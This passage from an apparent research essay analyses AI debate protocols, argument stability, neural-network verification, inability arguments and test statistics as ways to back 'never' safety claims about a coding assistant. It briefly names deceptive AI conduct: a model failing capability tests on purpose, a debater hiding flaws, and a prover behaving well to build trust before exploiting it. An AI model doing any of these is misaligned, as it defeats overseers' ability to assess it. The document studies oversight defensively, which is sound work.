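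Each split makes Bob's error ten times smaller. After six splits, he gives the last request a 0.999999 probability of being safe. The judge finds that it is safe, and Alice earns one millionth, so Bob is barely penalized even though he was completely wrong about the main claim.

Lying costs Bob one millionth, and honesty would cost him the starting payment, so he gains by lying only if the starting payment is larger. If the designers set ρ to 2, the payment is 1/2^7, or 1/128, and he does much better by lying. If they set ρ to 10, the payment is 1/10^7, or one ten-millionth, and he has no reason to lie.

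The completeness theorem states that if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable wherever the debate may go, she receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 2, Bob's error could shrink by at most half at each split, so at least 1/64 of it would remain when the judge ruled, more than the 1/128 he was trying to save.

Bob says exactly the same things about the main claim and the batches in both examples. In one he is honestly uncertain about where a failure is, and in the other there is no failure. Alice can't show the difference by pointing to any single probability he gives, because each is nearly right. The difference appears only when someone adds up the doubts across the whole list.

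The protocol withholds the reward when a claim is true but unstable. This makes it less useful, since a developer with a perfectly safe assistant may be unable to get a "never" verdict. The protocol remains as safe in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense, because soundness still limits the reward for a false claim. They also point out that the designers can detect the problem from Alice's average payoff, which stays below a threshold known in advance when training has failed. But the designers can't tell from low payoffs alone whether the assistant is unsafe or Alice just lacks a stable argument.

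### How far an error can grow

To define ρ, let z₁, …, z_q be the correct answers to the q subclaims, and let f be the rule that turns answers into a verdict. Bob's probabilities amount to drawing a set of answers z′ at random. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of drawing z′,

P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every i ⟹ P(f(z′) ≠ f(z)) ≤ ρε.

If Bob has at most an ε chance of being wrong on each subclaim, he has at most a ρε chance of being wrong about the verdict. The smallest ρ for which this holds is the largest factor by which errors can grow.

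The first version of the paper instead limited the chance of Bob making an error on each subclaim, given the answers to the earlier ones. It also required ρ to be below 1. That left out errors that occur together. In a majority vote over three true subclaims, each with a 0.1 percent chance of error, the verdict is wrong about three times in a million if the errors are independent. But Bob can make the errors come in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs occurring 0.05 percent of the time. His answer to each subclaim is still wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, but the verdict is wrong 0.15 percent of the time, so ρ is 1.5. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any verdict that some set of errors could change.

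Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ equals a quantity that computer scientists already used, called fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if changing the answers to exactly those subclaims changes the verdict. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) gives the standard definition: put as much total weight as possible on the sensitive blocks without any single subclaim carrying more than 1. In symbols,

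ρ = max Σ_B w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every B and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every i,

where B ranges over the sensitive blocks and the second sum includes only those that contain subclaim i. The link with Bob's errors is direct. If he gets exactly the subclaims in block B wrong with probability ε × w_B, the limit of 1 per subclaim keeps his error on each within ε, and the chance that the verdict is wrong is ε times the total weight.

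*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the range of ρ with a claim that holds if a majority of published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do, the claim can be false only if she has misdescribed at least a quarter of those papers, so ρ is 4. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, a single mistake among the 50 would reverse the result, so Bob would have to check them all.

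### The value of ρ for "never" and for "at least once"

The calculation for a "never" claim uses only this definition. It is new, except that Li and colleagues also give the value when every subclaim is true. Let the main claim be "all q subclaims are safe", meaning that none of the q batches contains a failure.

If all q batches are safe, a wrong answer on any one of them changes the verdict, so every non-empty block is sensitive. Giving each single-batch block a weight of 1 produces a total of q. No other weighting gives a larger total, because every block contains at least one batch and the total weight on the q batches is at most q, so ρ = q.

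Suppose instead that some batches are unsafe. The verdict changes to "safe" only if Bob is wrong about every unsafe batch and right about every safe one. The only sensitive block is therefore the set of all unsafe batches, and its weight can't exceed 1. So ρ = 1, regardless of how many batches there are or how many are unsafe.

Rewording the claim doesn't change ρ, which is q when there is no failure and 1 when there is one. "At least one batch is unsafe" is true exactly when "all batches are safe" is false, so the same errors reverse the verdict on both. The fragile verdict is "it never happens", whether the judge reaches it by saying yes to the universal claim or no to the existential one.

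With 1,000 subclaims and a 0.1 percent chance of error on each, the gap is large. If all 1,000 are safe and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

so a true "safe" verdict flips 63 percent of the time. If Bob can arrange for the errors to occur one at a time, it flips every time. If exactly one subclaim is unsafe, the verdict flips only if Bob misses that one and raises no false alarm about the other 999, which happens about 0.04 percent of the time with independent errors and can never happen more than 0.1 percent of the time. To keep a true "safe" verdict right 95 percent of the time, the independent errors would have to be as rare as one in 20,000 on each subclaim.

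A false alarm about a specific request is harmless, because a reviewer can look at that request again. But Bob never has to name a specific request. He can spread a small doubt over all of them, and a second look at any one removes only a tiny part of it.

### Splitting a million requests

In the recursion, ρ multiplies from level to level. Splitting the list of a million requests ten ways at each level takes six levels. The table compares this with splitting the list in halves, and with a hypothetical argument that splits ten ways but has a ρ of only 2.

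| Argument | ρ | Levels (d) | Guaranteed reward, 1/ρ^(d+1) | Debates before a useful signal, about ρ^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All safe", split ten ways | 10 | 6 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| "All safe", split in halves | 2 | 20 | 1 in 2,097,152 | 1,048,576 |
| Stabler argument, split ten ways | 2 | 6 | 1 in 128 | 64 |

The stabler argument guarantees a reward 78,125 times larger than the plain one. Splitting in halves also lowers ρ to 2, but needs twenty levels, and the total is again about a million. For a plain "all safe" claim, the numbers at the different levels always multiply to the number of requests, so rearranging the tree can't remove the fragility. The stabler argument would need a different way of supporting each claim, such as redundant evidence.

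In what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call naive recursive debate, Bob searches for the false subclaim by picking at random. With q subclaims and d levels, he finds a single hidden failure once in q^d debates, or once in a million here. Prover-estimator debate improves on this only if ρ is smaller than q. A plain "never" claim has ρ = q, so prover-estimator debate needs about as many debates as random picking.

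A high ρ also raises the bound on Bob's size. To keep a liar's gains well below the honest reward, Bob's probabilities have to be accurate to within a fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1), and the bound grows with the inverse square of that margin. Raising ρ from 2 to 10 multiplies the bound by about six billion.

"At least once" behaves very differently if Alice knows a failing request. Suppose Bob insists that the assistant never fails. That requires every batch to be clean, so to be consistent he must also give probability 1 to the bad batch being clean. Alice follows the bad batch down through the six splits. At the end, Bob is certain that a failing request is safe, and he loses a full point when the judge checks it, so his error hasn't shrunk through the splits.

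Alice has to stay on the failing branch to get this result. If she moved to a clean batch, all its parts would be safe and ρ would be 10 again. A critic who knows that a failure exists but can't locate it therefore doesn't benefit from the low ρ. The designers also have to fix the weights before anyone knows the answer. If they choose ρ = 10 so that an honest "never" can win, they also cut the starting reward for an honest "at least once" to one ten-millionth.

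### Could a better protocol avoid the problem?

Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol that judges sensitivity openly. Alice splits the claim into parts and states an answer to each. Bob then calculates ρ for her argument, and she loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. If Alice is lying about the main claim, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a part she is also lying about. Over d levels, the judge therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

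This guarantee holds for each question, so it suits a verdict on a single assistant better than an average does. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice. But the protocol leaves "never" just as fragile. With a limit of 2, an honest Alice who splits the million requests ten ways loses in the first round. With a limit of 10, she can win, but catching a liar with 95 percent probability could take about three million runs. For an argument with ρ = 2 and six levels, about 190 runs would be enough.

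They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. They count Bob and the judge as one checker that sees Alice's whole argument. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − δ, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2δ) × ρ^d queries. For the million requests and 90 percent reliability, that is 800,000 queries, provided that the requests are separate questions whose answers don't determine one another. The judge alone may need only about log n queries, according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), but that count leaves out the work a debater does to find the right place to look.

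The same barrier appears when there is only one debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how a weak verifier could check a single untrusted AI system whose work relies on human judgements. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that no such method works for all computations. If a computation's result depends on every human answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the answers is wrong, and the number of checks in their protocols grows roughly as 1/ε. A "never" claim about a million requests satisfies that assumption only if ε is below one millionth, so the verifier saves no checks.

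Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that a few mistakes could overturn isn't very meaningful. This is reasonable for a contract or a literature review. It is less convincing for safety claims, where one vulnerability in a million answers may be what the developer wants to rule out. In that case, the claim itself is sensitive to a single counterexample, and using a less sensitive procedure would mean testing a different claim.

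### Claims that have no short proof

The completeness theorem has another restriction, unrelated to ρ. It covers only questions for which both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof of manageable length that someone with access to human judgement can check. The list of a million requests qualifies, because the million checks can serve as the proof. The claim about all 10^470 requests of 100 tokens may not qualify, because a true "never" may have no short proof.

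An exhaustive split of those requests would have 470 levels, and Alice would need to know the right answer for every batch she defends. She could not find that out by running the assistant. The theorem therefore establishes nothing about such a claim unless Alice has a general argument for it.

A claim can have a short proof and still be knife-edge. Suppose Alice has a 200-step proof that the assistant never inserts a vulnerability. The proof is short, but if every step must be right, splitting it once into its steps gives ρ = 200. The assistant that can only return ten stored snippets also has a short proof, with ρ = 10 and one level of splitting. Its "never" verdict is knife-edge in the technical sense, but this hardly matters, because the judge can check all ten snippets. Fragility becomes a practical problem when there are too many subclaims to check individually, or when the judge can't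 decide each one reliably.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, co-author of the 2020 work on obfuscated arguments, raised the problem of conjunctions (claims that require every part to be true) in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was commenting on the first version, which required ρ to be below 1. She read this as requiring the error in a main claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which would exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, including conjunctions and proofs that need every step to be correct. She praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are, and said the protocol didn't solve the 2020 examples.

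In one of those examples, the dishonest debater falsely claims that none of many ranges contains a factor of a huge number, and the honest debater relies on a long but correct proof that a primality test works. Barnes said she had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. A judge can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then debaters who make honest arguments of the same shape lose too. She thought a good protocol would have to distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones, perhaps by testing whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. She also thought that stability trades off against the size of the argument, and that the important quantity is how quickly exploring the argument reveals who is lying.

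Irving agreed with her general assessment and said that he and his colleagues wanted more experiments with human participants and datasets designed to expose obfuscation. On conjunctions, he replied that stability and compactness are two of three requirements, and the third is that Alice must know the correct answer to each subclaim. Without the third, one could use algebra to rewrite a problem so that it had plenty of independent evidence and turn that evidence into stability, but Alice might be unable to answer the rewritten subclaims. His reply explains why stability can't be the only condition, but it doesn't provide a stable argument for a conjunction.

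Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a prover may know the right answer but have only an unstable argument for it. They suggest, as an optimistic hope, that claims might fall into two classes. Some depend precisely on every step, as mathematical proofs do, and for these the debaters could supply proofs that a computer program checks. Others rest on noisy evidence, and prover-estimator debate would handle them. A "never" claim about code may well belong to both classes, since it depends on every request and the judgement on each request can be uncertain.

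The correction changes Barnes's objection but doesn't remove it. Since ρ may now be larger than 1, the theorem no longer excludes conjunctions, but it guarantees an honest prover less as they get longer. The guarantee is still useful for a conjunction of ten parts, but not for one of a million. Barnes was concerned with the rate at which evidence of lying appears, which is close to the 1/ρ^d that Li and colleagues later proved to be the best possible with black-box judgement.

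### A first attempt to train the debaters

All of this assumes that training leads the debaters to good strategies. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models as a prover and an estimator in *When Debate Fails*, published in June 2026, a month before the correction. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular answer was correct, and the prover split it into subclaims about the passage. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge, checking the final subclaim several times and deciding by majority.

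Both debaters, the estimator and the prover, began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator learned after every iteration from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The prover learned every fifth iteration, through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

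Neither debater clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the starting model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level even though it was given the passage.

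Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory don't automatically produce strategies that models can learn, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence that it is structural is weak. They list small models, shallow debates, unreliable rewards and a lack of training in how to split claims as likely causes, and they leave open whether larger experiments would succeed. The abstract also describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much exploitation.

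The experiment is even weaker evidence about the fragility of "never". It included no deliberately hidden flaws and didn't compare arguments with high and low ρ. The subclaims often failed to support the main claim, so the debates didn't meet the theorem's conditions. A test of the prediction would need debaters that can already split claims sensibly and estimate probabilities well. It could give them lists of requests with no failure and lists with one known failure, and measure whether the lists with no failure become harder for honest provers to defend as they get longer.

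## Can "never" be argued without checking every input?

The claim about a million requests is fragile because the argument for it goes request by request. Some "never" claims have better arguments. Calling a number prime means that no smaller number except 1 divides it, and a mathematician can prove this without trying the smaller numbers.

### A short certificate for a prime

The number 8,053 is prime, unlike 8,051, which is 83 × 97. One way to confirm this is to divide it by every number from 2 to 89. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, showed that every prime also has a much shorter kind of proof. For 8,053, the proof starts by factoring the number just below it:

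8052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61.

It then lists the remainders that five powers of 2 leave on division by 8,053:

2^8052 ≡ 1, 2^4026 ≡ 8052, 2^2684 ≡ 3497, 2^732 ≡ 2180, 2^132 ≡ 6694 (mod 8053).

The last four exponents are 8,052 divided by 2, 3, 11 and 61. As the exponent grows, the remainders repeat in a cycle that ends at each 1. Because 2^8052 leaves 1, the length of the cycle divides 8,052. If the cycle were shorter than 8,052, its length would also divide one of those four exponents, and that power would leave 1, but none of the four does. The cycle therefore contains 8,052 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 8,052. Since 8,053 is odd, no power of 2 shares a factor with it, and neither does the remainder of any power of 2. So no number from 2 to 8,052 divides 8,053.

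A complete certificate must also prove, in the same way, that 2, 3, 11 and 61 are prime. Pratt showed that the certificate for a prime p needs only about 4 log₂ p lines. For a prime the size of RSA-2048, that is about 8,200 lines, compared with up to 10^308 trial divisions.

A short proof can still be hard to find. Finding Pratt's certificate that p is prime requires factoring p − 1, which may be infeasible for large p. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to prove that a number is prime, but there is no guarantee that anyone will find a faster way to prove a safety claim. Pratt remarked that for almost every other set known to have short proofs of both membership and non-membership, an easy way to find those proofs was also known.

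### Why the number of steps does no harm here

The certificate is a conjunction, like the 200-step proof about the assistant. It has 8,192 lines, so its ρ is 8,192. By the stability measure used for debate, it is more fragile than a list of 1,000 batches of requests.

A large ρ matters only if the lines are uncertain. If a person checks the certificate and wrongly objects to one correct line in a thousand, independently each time, at least one false alarm is almost certain. If a computer checks it instead and gets one line in 10^15 wrong, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most ρ times that, or about 8 in 10^12, even in the worst case. The computer can check every line, so no debate is needed to choose which one to examine.

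The method or the checking program could still be wrong. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by writing a proof that the method is correct and having a computer check it. *Pratt Certificate*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, does this for Pratt's system. It proves that only primes have certificates (soundness), that every prime has one (completeness), and that the certificates' length is limited.

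### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

Programs called verifiers try to do something similar for neural networks. Many calculate limits on each unit's output across a whole region of inputs. An example is a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. One computes ReLU(x), the other ReLU(−x), and the network adds the results. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

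Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The verifier therefore splits the region at zero, giving two cases that together cover its infinitely many inputs. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1.

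A larger network may need a great many splits. If k units can each be on or off within the region, the verifier may have to consider 2^k combinations. Verifiers use tighter limits to avoid most of them, but Sälzer and Lange's NP-hardness result makes it unlikely that any method avoids them for every network.

The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each value can move up or down by at most two steps, it has five possible settings, so there are 5^3072, or about 10^2147, versions of the photograph. That is far more than the 10^470 requests of 100 tokens, yet one proof can cover every version if the calculated limits are tight enough.

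Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams that worked on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, which made it harder to tune a tool to particular problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which compared tools on scalability and speed.

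Scale is still the main obstacle to verifying a language model. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model, has about 350,000 hidden units in its feed-forward layers. That is well below the few million neurons at which verification becomes a challenge, but the model recomputes these units for every token, so a 100-token request already involves about 35 million values. Each token of the answer adds more. The steps that combine information from different tokens are also harder to bound than a ReLU.

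A verifier also has to account for the arithmetic the deployed network uses. Computers round decimal numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the running program. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. If a network's output is very close to a limit, rounding could push it over.

### Defining the bad outcome for a machine

The competitions use one standard file format for the network and another for the property the verifier has to prove. The second format can easily express a property such as "the output stays below 1.5", but not "the assistant never inserts a vulnerability", because nobody has written a formula that separates vulnerable code from safe code in every case.

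The developer could replace a broad "never" claim with a narrower one that is precise enough to verify in principle, such as "The assistant never writes a call to `gets`." This C function reads input of any length into a fixed amount of memory, which lets an attacker overwrite the memory that follows. But a proof of this claim would cover only a tiny share of the vulnerabilities that users care about, and the assistant could still write an equally dangerous function under another name.

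If vulnerabilities are defined by what a program does, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has one. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies to any non-trivial program behaviour. A checker can still block every vulnerable program if it is allowed to reject some safe ones too. The developer could require the assistant to supply a formal proof with each program, for instance that it never writes outside its own memory, and have a small checker block any program whose proof fails.

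The "never" claim would then apply to the assistant and the checker together. If the checker is correct, no program with that fault reaches the user, whatever the request, the random choices or the assistant's hidden triggers. The developer needs to verify only the checker, which may be a few thousand lines of ordinary code. This is probably the most realistic way to prove a universal claim about a system that contains a large language model.

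With this guarantee, users lose every safe program that the assistant can't prove safe. The guarantee also covers only the faults the developer has defined. For example, a program that never writes outside its own memory may still store a password in plain text.

### Ruling out a whole class with one law

Formal proof is not the only way to avoid checking cases. Suppose an inventor shows a company a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. The inventor plugs in a lamp, and it lights up. An engineer who says the box can't work doesn't need to examine every machine anyone could build. The engineer can argue as follows:

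1. Energy can change form, but nothing creates it.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box contains only a limited amount of energy and receives none from outside.
4. Therefore the box can't produce electricity forever.

The argument rules out infinitely many designs but has only four parts to get right, the three premises and the inference. When all four are correct, ρ = 4. If the engineer supports these parts with evidence that is no more fragile, and the argument has two levels, prover-estimator debate guarantees a reward of 1/4³, or 1/64, compared with one ten-millionth for the plain argument about a million requests.

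The argument works only for a judge who accepts the law or can be led to it. If the company's director doesn't know what energy is, the glowing lamp may persuade him more than the argument does. The engineer can break the first premise down further, until it rests on an experiment the director can run. But a few experiments don't establish a law about all machines unless the director also accepts the concepts that connect them. Without those concepts, the engineer has to go back to discussing one type of machine at a time.

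In a debate, the director is supposed to judge only one disputed point, without having to understand the whole argument. This helps if the debaters know where they disagree. It helps less if the inventor sincerely believes in the box and neither side can find the mistake in its design, because that is again an obfuscated argument.

The wording of the claim also has to match the law. A box containing radioactive material could produce electricity for decades, so the argument rules out a box that runs "forever" but not one that runs "longer than the director will live".

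### From "never does" to "cannot do"

The closest equivalent for an AI system is an inability argument, the argument that the model can't do X at all. If a model lacks the skill to plan and carry out an attack on a company's network, no request will make it do so. The argument also covers hidden triggers, since a trigger can only activate abilities the model already has, unless the input itself supplies the missing knowledge.

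The claim that a model "cannot" do something is also universal, but testers can support it better than the claim that it "does not". Skills usually build on one another, so if a model fails at simple attacks even with hints and good tools, that is evidence that it would also fail at long ones without help. Many different failures support the same general conclusion, whereas a safe answer to one request may be little evidence of how the model will answer the next.

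A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence that it lacks a skill if the testers didn't try hard enough to bring the skill out. Better instructions, additional tools or further training may reveal a skill that earlier tests missed. A model might also fail on purpose. A developer who says a model "cannot" do something therefore has to specify which tools and how much further training the claim covers, just as the engineer has to distinguish "forever" from "for decades".

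Arguing from inability helps little with the coding assistant, because writing flawed code takes no skill and a less capable assistant may do it more often. The developer could at most argue that the assistant cannot hide a deliberate flaw well enough to get it past expert reviewers.

Developers set capability thresholds, levels of skill at which they expect a model to need stronger safeguards. If a model is clearly below a threshold, its developer can argue that it can't cause the harm. In 2026, models passed some of these thresholds, so developers could no longer make that argument for those capabilities. A developer must then argue that the model won't use the skill or that safeguards will stop it. The model's behaviour and the safeguards can both depend on the input, so there may again be a rare request on which they fail.

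An inability argument may hold if it concerns what the model has access to. An assistant on a computer with no network connection can't send a file to an outside server, however skilled it is. But this claim is about the whole installation, so anyone making it has to show that the file can't get out another way, including through the people who read the assistant's output.

### Making up for uncertain steps with more evidence

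Most safety evidence is less certain than arithmetic and applies less broadly than a physical law. The June 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper proposed to compensate for this with redundancy, using a simplified version of John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues started with the record of a computation that checks a claim. Small tests confirm the individual steps, and each higher layer checks whether every test in a group below it passed. The researchers replaced each entry in the record with the majority answer from κ separate pieces of evidence. They did the same at every higher layer, taking the majority answer from κ copies of the layer below, each with fresh evidence.

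Suppose the claim is that all 1,000 batches of requests are safe, and each piece of evidence is wrong 10 percent of the time. With 21 independent pieces of evidence for each batch, the majority is wrong about a given batch only 1.4 times in a million, so the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the 1,000 batches is about 0.14 percent. With a single check for each batch, wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, that chance is 63 percent.

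The method needs a lot of evidence because the copies multiply from layer to layer. An argument with d layers requires κ^d pieces of evidence for each original entry, which is about 86 million when κ = 21 and d = 6.

The protocol also needs the pieces of evidence to be strongly independent, meaning that each must be likely to be right regardless of whether the others are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the protocol can't confirm this by asking the judge more questions, so the assurance must come from elsewhere. A lack of independence affects safety as well as usefulness, because if all the evidence shares a flaw, the judge may confirm every piece and still reach the wrong conclusion.

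The July 2026 version no longer uses majority vote to build a stable argument. Its main theorem assumes that the prover has one. The corrected definition of ρ also allows errors to occur together, so extra votes no longer help a conjunction.

This follows from a short calculation. Suppose κ is odd, all q batches are safe, and all κ pieces of evidence for each batch are correct. Reversing the verdict on one batch takes at least (κ + 1)/2 wrong pieces. No piece may carry a total weight above 1, so the κ pieces for a batch can support a weight of at most κ divided by (κ + 1)/2. Spreading the weight evenly over all groups of that size reaches this limit. Adding up the batches gives

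ρ = q × 2κ/(κ + 1).

With one piece per batch, ρ is still q. It rises to 1.5q with three pieces and about 1.9q with 21, and it approaches 2q as the batch size κ grows. Adding votes to every part of a "never" claim therefore makes its worst case slightly worse.

Redundancy does lower ρ if each piece of evidence bears on the whole claim. If a simple majority of correct pieces decides the claim directly, q is 1 and ρ stays below 2 however many pieces there are. The tests behind an inability argument come closer to this than a list of clean answers does, because each test is evidence about the model's general skill. A developer with a fragile "never" argument should therefore look for evidence that covers many inputs at once before collecting more reviews of each batch.

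### What a small correlation does

Even evidence about the whole claim loses value if its errors are related. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the i-th piece of evidence is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose every piece has the same error probability p, so that its variance is σ² = p(1 − p), and every pair of pieces has the same correlation c. The variance of the average error is then

Var(average) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)c].

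The term nσ² comes from the individual pieces, and the other term from the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. If the pieces were independent, the variance for m of them would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent pieces that would be equally informative about the average:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)c).

For large n, this approaches 1/c. If c is only 0.01, 100 pieces of evidence count as about 50, 1,000 as about 91, and a million still as fewer than 100.

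Even this is too optimistic about the chance of a wrong majority. If 100 independent pieces of evidence are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the probability that most are wrong is below 10^-20. But suppose a shared mistake occurs in about 0.56 percent of cases, and when it does, each piece is wrong slightly more than half the time. In all other cases, each is wrong about 9.8 percent of the time. The overall error rate is still 10 percent and the correlation is still about 0.01. With enough pieces, the majority is wrong nearly every time the shared mistake occurs, so adding more evidence leaves the majority's error rate near 0.56 percent.

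A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, makes a similar argument, though its author says that no specialist in debate had checked it. It describes a blind spot that makes all the evidence fail together. Each piece looks as reliable as independent evidence would, so checking the pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the blind spot. The conclusion that a shared error sets a minimum failure rate follows from the example above and doesn't depend on the post.

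AI reviewers can easily share a blind spot. Ten reviewers based on models with similar training data might all have learned from the same outdated examples of encryption code. Each could perform well on ordinary tests, and all ten could still approve the same weak routine. A developer who counted them as ten independent opinions would be far too confident.

### Can anyone test for independence?

An auditor can look for shared errors by giving reviewers programs whose flaws are already known. If two reviewers are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of the programs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.01, both are wrong on 1.09 percent. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes roughly 50,000 programs for one pair of reviewers. Comparing many pairs would reduce that number, but a correlation this small is still hard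 to measure.

The test programs also have to resemble the cases that matter. A dishonest prover can choose evidence that shares a kind of flaw the auditor never thought to include in the tests. The forum post suggests keeping records of past debates with the same prover and refusing to trust a majority if the measured correlation leaves too much risk. It acknowledges that a patient prover could exploit this by behaving well until it had built up a good record.

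AISI lists independence of evidence as an open research problem. It asks how to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, and expects the answer to vary between fields and between experimental evidence and abstract argument. It also asks which notion of independence a proof of soundness needs, for which topics that notion is realistic, and how to test it there. It asks, too, whether debaters could settle disputes about independence through further debate. That might work for a particular suspicion, such as two reviewers having used the same source, but the further debate also needs evidence, whose independence can be questioned in turn. Finally, AISI asks whether methods based on Bayesian probability could work with a weaker assumption than independence.

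In its agenda, AISI also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point, such as the step that defines what the question means, and more evidence can't remove this difficulty. If the developer's definition of a vulnerability leaves out passwords stored in plain text, even a thousand independent reviews will answer the wrong question. The existing theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows such steps, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It hopes researchers can prove that a weaker requirement is enough, because an accidental mistake at such a point should do less damage than one a debater chose deliberately.

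## How far can clean tests support "never"?

A developer with neither a proof nor a general argument can still run tests. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant randomly samples a million requests of the kind customers send, reviewers check every answer, and none contains a vulnerability. The assistant then goes on sale and answers a billion requests, which a popular product may receive in a day. How strongly the tests support the claim that the assistant never produces a vulnerability depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand and on whether the tests could have triggered a failure.

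### What a million clean tests rule out

Let p be the assistant's failure rate, the probability that it inserts a vulnerability when it answers a random request. If the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Statisticians often reject a value of p if it would make the observed result less than 5 percent likely. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives

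p = (ln 20)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a million clean tests put an upper limit of about three in a million on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. An assistant at that limit would produce about 3,000 vulnerabilities in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests, and an assistant at the new limit would still produce one vulnerability in a billion uses on average.

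The ceiling also depends on how many vulnerabilities the reviewers catch. If they miss half, the ceiling doubles to six in a million. If they never notice a certain kind of vulnerability, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

The 95 percent is not the probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the ceiling. To calculate such a probability, one has to say how likely the different rates were before the tests. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in the eighteenth century, treated every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m uses are all clean is then

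∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With m = 1, this is Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). After a million clean tests, the next request has only about a one in a million chance of failing. The next million requests have about a 50 percent chance of all being clean, and the next billion have a chance of only 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent sure of a clean billion, the developer would need about 19 billion clean tests.

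### Giving "never" a probability in advance

Laplace's assumption excludes "never" from the start. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability that the rate is exactly 0 is zero, and no number of tests can raise it. A developer who thinks the assistant may really be free of the fault should therefore set aside some probability for p = 0. If that share is c, Bayes' rule gives

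P(p = 0 | n clean tests) = c / (c + (1 − c) × L),

where L is the average probability of n clean tests if the failure rate is not zero.

Suppose c is 1 percent, and the other 99 percent is spread evenly over the rates from 0 to 1. L is then 1/(n + 1), or about one in a million, and the clean tests raise the probability of "never" from 1 percent to 99.99 percent. The chance of a clean billion is also 99.99 percent, compared with 0.1 percent under Laplace's assumption.

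This apparently strong support for "never" comes mostly from comparing it with a weak alternative. An even spread puts 90 percent of its weight on failure rates above one in ten and only a millionth on rates below one in a million. Few people would expect a commercial assistant to put a vulnerability in more than a tenth of its answers, so the serious alternative to "never" is "very rarely".

If the alternative is a failure rate of one in a billion, a million tests would still all be clean 99.9 percent of the time. L is then 0.999, and the clean tests raise the probability of "never" only from 1 percent to 1.001 percent. A less extreme choice is to spread the remaining 99 percent evenly over orders of magnitude, so that a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is as likely as one between 1 and 10 percent. If the lowest rate is one in a trillion, the clean tests raise the probability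 of "never" to about 2 percent.

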